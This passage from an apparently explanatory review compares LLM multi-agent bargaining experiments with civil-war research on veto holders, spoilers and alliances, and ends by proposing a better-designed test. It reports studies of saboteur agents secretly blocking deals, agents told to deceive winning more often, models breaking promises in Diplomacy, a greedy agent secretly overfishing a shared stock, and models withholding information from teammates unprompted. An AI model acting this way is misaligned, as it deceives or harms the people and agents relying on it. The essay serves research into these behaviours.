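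Under majority rule, where nobody has a veto, 15 of 24 offers passed, and each made some group worse off than no deal would have. Under unanimity, where everyone has a veto, only two of 24 passed, and both benefited all three groups. Vetoes therefore protected the weakest party but made agreement much rarer, even though a settlement that everyone preferred was always available. Ali notes that unanimity can also delay agreement in experiments with people.

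Another experiment explains why the parties missed those settlements. Ali ran 60 games with a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in which the agent whose group stood to lose could first ask for a plan. It always asked for one that would benefit everyone. The proposer offered such a plan in only 6 games, although a random choice from the four listed plans would have produced one half the time. In one game, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second group's agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second group's agent vetoed it.

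When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered one that helped everyone in 31 of 60 games. Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 such offers, and the losing party vetoed the other 83. In those 83 cases the proposer had asked for too much, but a list of votes alone would make the veto holder look like the obstacle. Studies of civil wars could likewise misplace the blame if they record who rejected a deal but not what else was on offer.

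Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying the number of veto holders, but it compares only none with three. No study here has raised the number step by step while keeping the parties and their aims the same. Ali's agents also get only one final offer, so we can't tell whether vetoes prevent agreement or only delay it.

### One hostile member

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, rebuilt the 2023 game so that agents actually vote. Five parties negotiate for up to 15 rounds, and a proposal passes if four accept it. One agent secretly wants no deal, and if it votes no, the proposal passes only if all four honest agents accept. In the main version, two of the honest agents are hard bargainers, told to concede only after seeing evidence that the others are unlikely to offer more. Each model played 200 games, and every game had a deal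 that all four honest agents could accept.

The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4-Mini agents reached agreement in 95.5 per cent of games despite the saboteur, though they sometimes accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal. The rate was 94.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 47 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 41.5 per cent for Grok-4.1-Fast. The two high rates show that one determined opponent doesn't necessarily stop the others from agreeing. Since every game had a saboteur, these figures don't show how much agreement it prevented.

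With Gemini and Grok, the honest agents caused much of the problem. Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72 per cent of the proposals that met their own minimums, and Grok's rejected 81 per cent. The deals they reached took 12 or 13 rounds on average. One agent reasoned in round 8 that it was "way too early to settle". This resembles holding out, but the researchers had told these agents to bargain hard. The agents also voted on each proposal at the same time, so none could gain by signing last.

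Agents that rated one another after each game usually worked out who the saboteur was. By the fifth game, Gemini and Grok agents trusted the saboteur less than they trusted any honest agent in at least 82.5 per cent of their assessments. The ratings alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. Grok's rate rose only when the researchers also told the agents how to use the ratings, from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent in a set of games with one hard bargainer. Honest agents sometimes rejected an acceptable deal because they expected the saboteur's vote to block it, although four votes were enough to pass it.

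*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) found a similar gap between noticing a hostile agent and responding well. In its experiments, a joint project succeeded only if every agent took part. The honest agents detected a betrayal within one round, yet about half kept cooperating.

Merely suspecting hostility can make agents less likely to agree. When Berdoz and colleagues warned Qwen3-14B agents that a hostile agent might be present, the rate of agreement on a number fell from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent, although there was no hostile agent. Adding one saboteur to eight honest agents made the success rate collapse, nearly always because time ran out. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agreement often failed even with few enough hostile agents for classical methods to guarantee it. Agreement recovered once the researchers added standard filters that screen out extreme proposals. Such filters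 work when nobody cares which number is chosen, but when the parties want different things, a filter can't distinguish a sincere extreme demand from sabotage.

None of the bargaining games with a saboteur tests whether a spoiler can undo a deal. The game ends when the agents agree, so the saboteur can't attack the agreement afterwards, and the doubts about a partner in Kydd and Walter's model never arise. These experiments also give the saboteur a vote in the negotiations, so they don't show what an armed group excluded from the talks would do. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) is somewhat closer, because its uncooperative agents can do damage without anyone's consent. In one case, a greedy agent secretly overfishes a shared stock until it collapses.

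### Alliances and comparisons with people

The best evidence on alliances comes from *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a conquest game based on the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, and each has a secret pair of regions to conquer. They can negotiate privately and send one another troops, but nothing enforces their promises. The study covers more than 1,100 games with six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families, including 82 games in which one of 40 human participants faced three AI opponents.

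The AI agents kept about 70 per cent of their agreements and the humans 65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling an agent to deal with only one partner lowered its win rate from 22.2 to 16.7 per cent, while telling it to deceive when necessary raised the rate to 32.7 per cent. Flexible alliances therefore helped agents win. But only one player can win the game, so every alliance has to end, whereas partners in a civil war can share a government afterwards, even if, as Christia argues, they have reason to fear one another.

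Promises were less reliable in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), where language models played the strategy game Diplomacy. The models broke between 60 and 78 per cent of their promises to support another player or join an attack, though they kept promises of defence and neutrality more often. How often agents betray one another seems to depend a good deal on the game and on what they promised.

There is little research on larger coalitions. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) observes that researchers had studied two-player games at length but neglected coalitions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports tests with 4, 8 and 16 agents, in which 73.2 per cent of groupings were stable when agents looked several steps ahead to compare staying with leaving, and 58.4 per cent when they used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A grouping counted as stable if no single agent would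 gain by moving, but several might still gain by leaving together, as a splinter group does. The figures also combine the tests of all three sizes, so they don't show whether groupings were less stable with more agents. Nobody has yet shown that AI agents form factions that last through changing circumstances.

People drive harder bargains than most of these agents. O'Neill and colleagues found that AI agents reached a deal in 94 per cent of their negotiations. Humans did so less often, though the paper gives their rate as 73.5 per cent in one place and 83.5 in another. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro agents in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. In the medium-difficulty version, AI agents achieved up to 62 per cent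 of the possible gains and people achieved 59 per cent, but the AI agents made more generous offers and accepted more of the offers they received.

A trade needed only two of the three players, so nobody in that experiment had a veto. Still, the two comparisons suggest that these games may understate how hard it would be for AI agents built to win to reach agreement. Companies train chatbots to be helpful, which probably makes them somewhat more agreeable in the games.

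### Why the games are weak evidence about conflict

In most of these experiments, researchers set the agents' aims. A game with an assigned saboteur can show what happens when one is present, but not how often one would appear. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gives some reason to think that agents can obstruct others without being assigned to. It tested eight models that were told to maximise their group's success, and some withheld information from other agents even though they lost nothing by sharing it. The models' performance ranged from under 20 to about 80 per cent of the maximum. This is worrying for teamwork, but failing to pass on a message is very different from having a cause and being willing to fight for it.

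The agents play for points, and losing them has no effect on an agent after the game. Most of the games also give agents no way to destroy anything. An agent that refuses a deal in the sports complex game immediately gets its fallback score and loses nothing more, while an armed group that refuses a deal has to survive the war. Chupilkin's game allows attacks, but the first attack ends the game, so there is no long war for a settlement to stop.

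In these experiments, one model usually plays every part. Its copies may interpret one another unusually well, or all make the same mistake, and either would distort the measured effect of adding parties. Results also depend on which models are combined. In one of the settings tested by Sarker and colleagues, honest Grok agents identified a Gemini saboteur 9.5 percentage points more often than a Grok one. In the 2023 game, success fell from 81 to 50 per cent when the weaker GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played everyone else.

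The wording of the instructions can affect results more than the number of parties or the presence of a saboteur. In the 2023 game, GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15 to 81 per cent depending on which reasoning steps the instructions asked for, even though the parties and their interests stayed the same. Any single percentage from these studies therefore applies only to a particular model and prompt. Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy, and they would be stronger if they held across several wordings.

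### A test closer to civil war

To match the civil-war research, an experiment would have to vary the number of veto holders while keeping the number of parties fixed. Suppose six agents have a combined strength of 300, and any agent with at least 50 can keep fighting alone and is therefore a veto holder. If two agents have 110 each and four have 20 each, there are two veto holders. If five have 56 each and one has 20, there are five. The agents' aims and total strength are the same in both cases, but each veto holder is weaker when there are five. Another set of games should therefore keep each veto holder's strength constant and let the total grow.

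Researchers would also need to control how many deals are acceptable. They could adjust the agents' fallback scores so that the same number of deals satisfied every veto holder, whether there were two or five. If agreement still took longer with five, the cause would have to be something other than fewer acceptable deals, such as hidden information or holding out. In a second version, they could let the number of acceptable deals fall as veto holders were added and measure how much more delay that caused. They could also include a group that only had to choose a number, as in the Berdoz experiment, to measure how much of the delay came from difficulty coordinating.

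The game would need to simulate a war in which each round without a settlement destroys part of the prize and agents learn about one another's hidden strength by fighting. Agents should be free to sign a partial settlement that leaves others out. The game should continue after signing, with the signatories having to disarm over several rounds while outsiders can still attack them, sometimes without being identified. This would directly test whether one excluded agent can undo the others' deal.

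The main outcome measured should be the hazard rate, as in the civil-war studies. An experiment would need about 210 completed wars, split evenly between two conditions, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the 32 per cent that *It Takes Two* found for government-rebel pairs. That is easily feasible, since Sarker and colleagues ran 200 games for a single condition. But the games should use many different disputes, because 200 repeats of one dispute could show only what happens in that dispute.

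Different models should play the parties, and groups of people should play the same games. The hardest thing to reproduce would be aims that come from something other than a prompt. Researchers could partly do this by training agents separately for rival owners, rewarding each agent according to its owner's results over many games, and then having the agents negotiate with each other.
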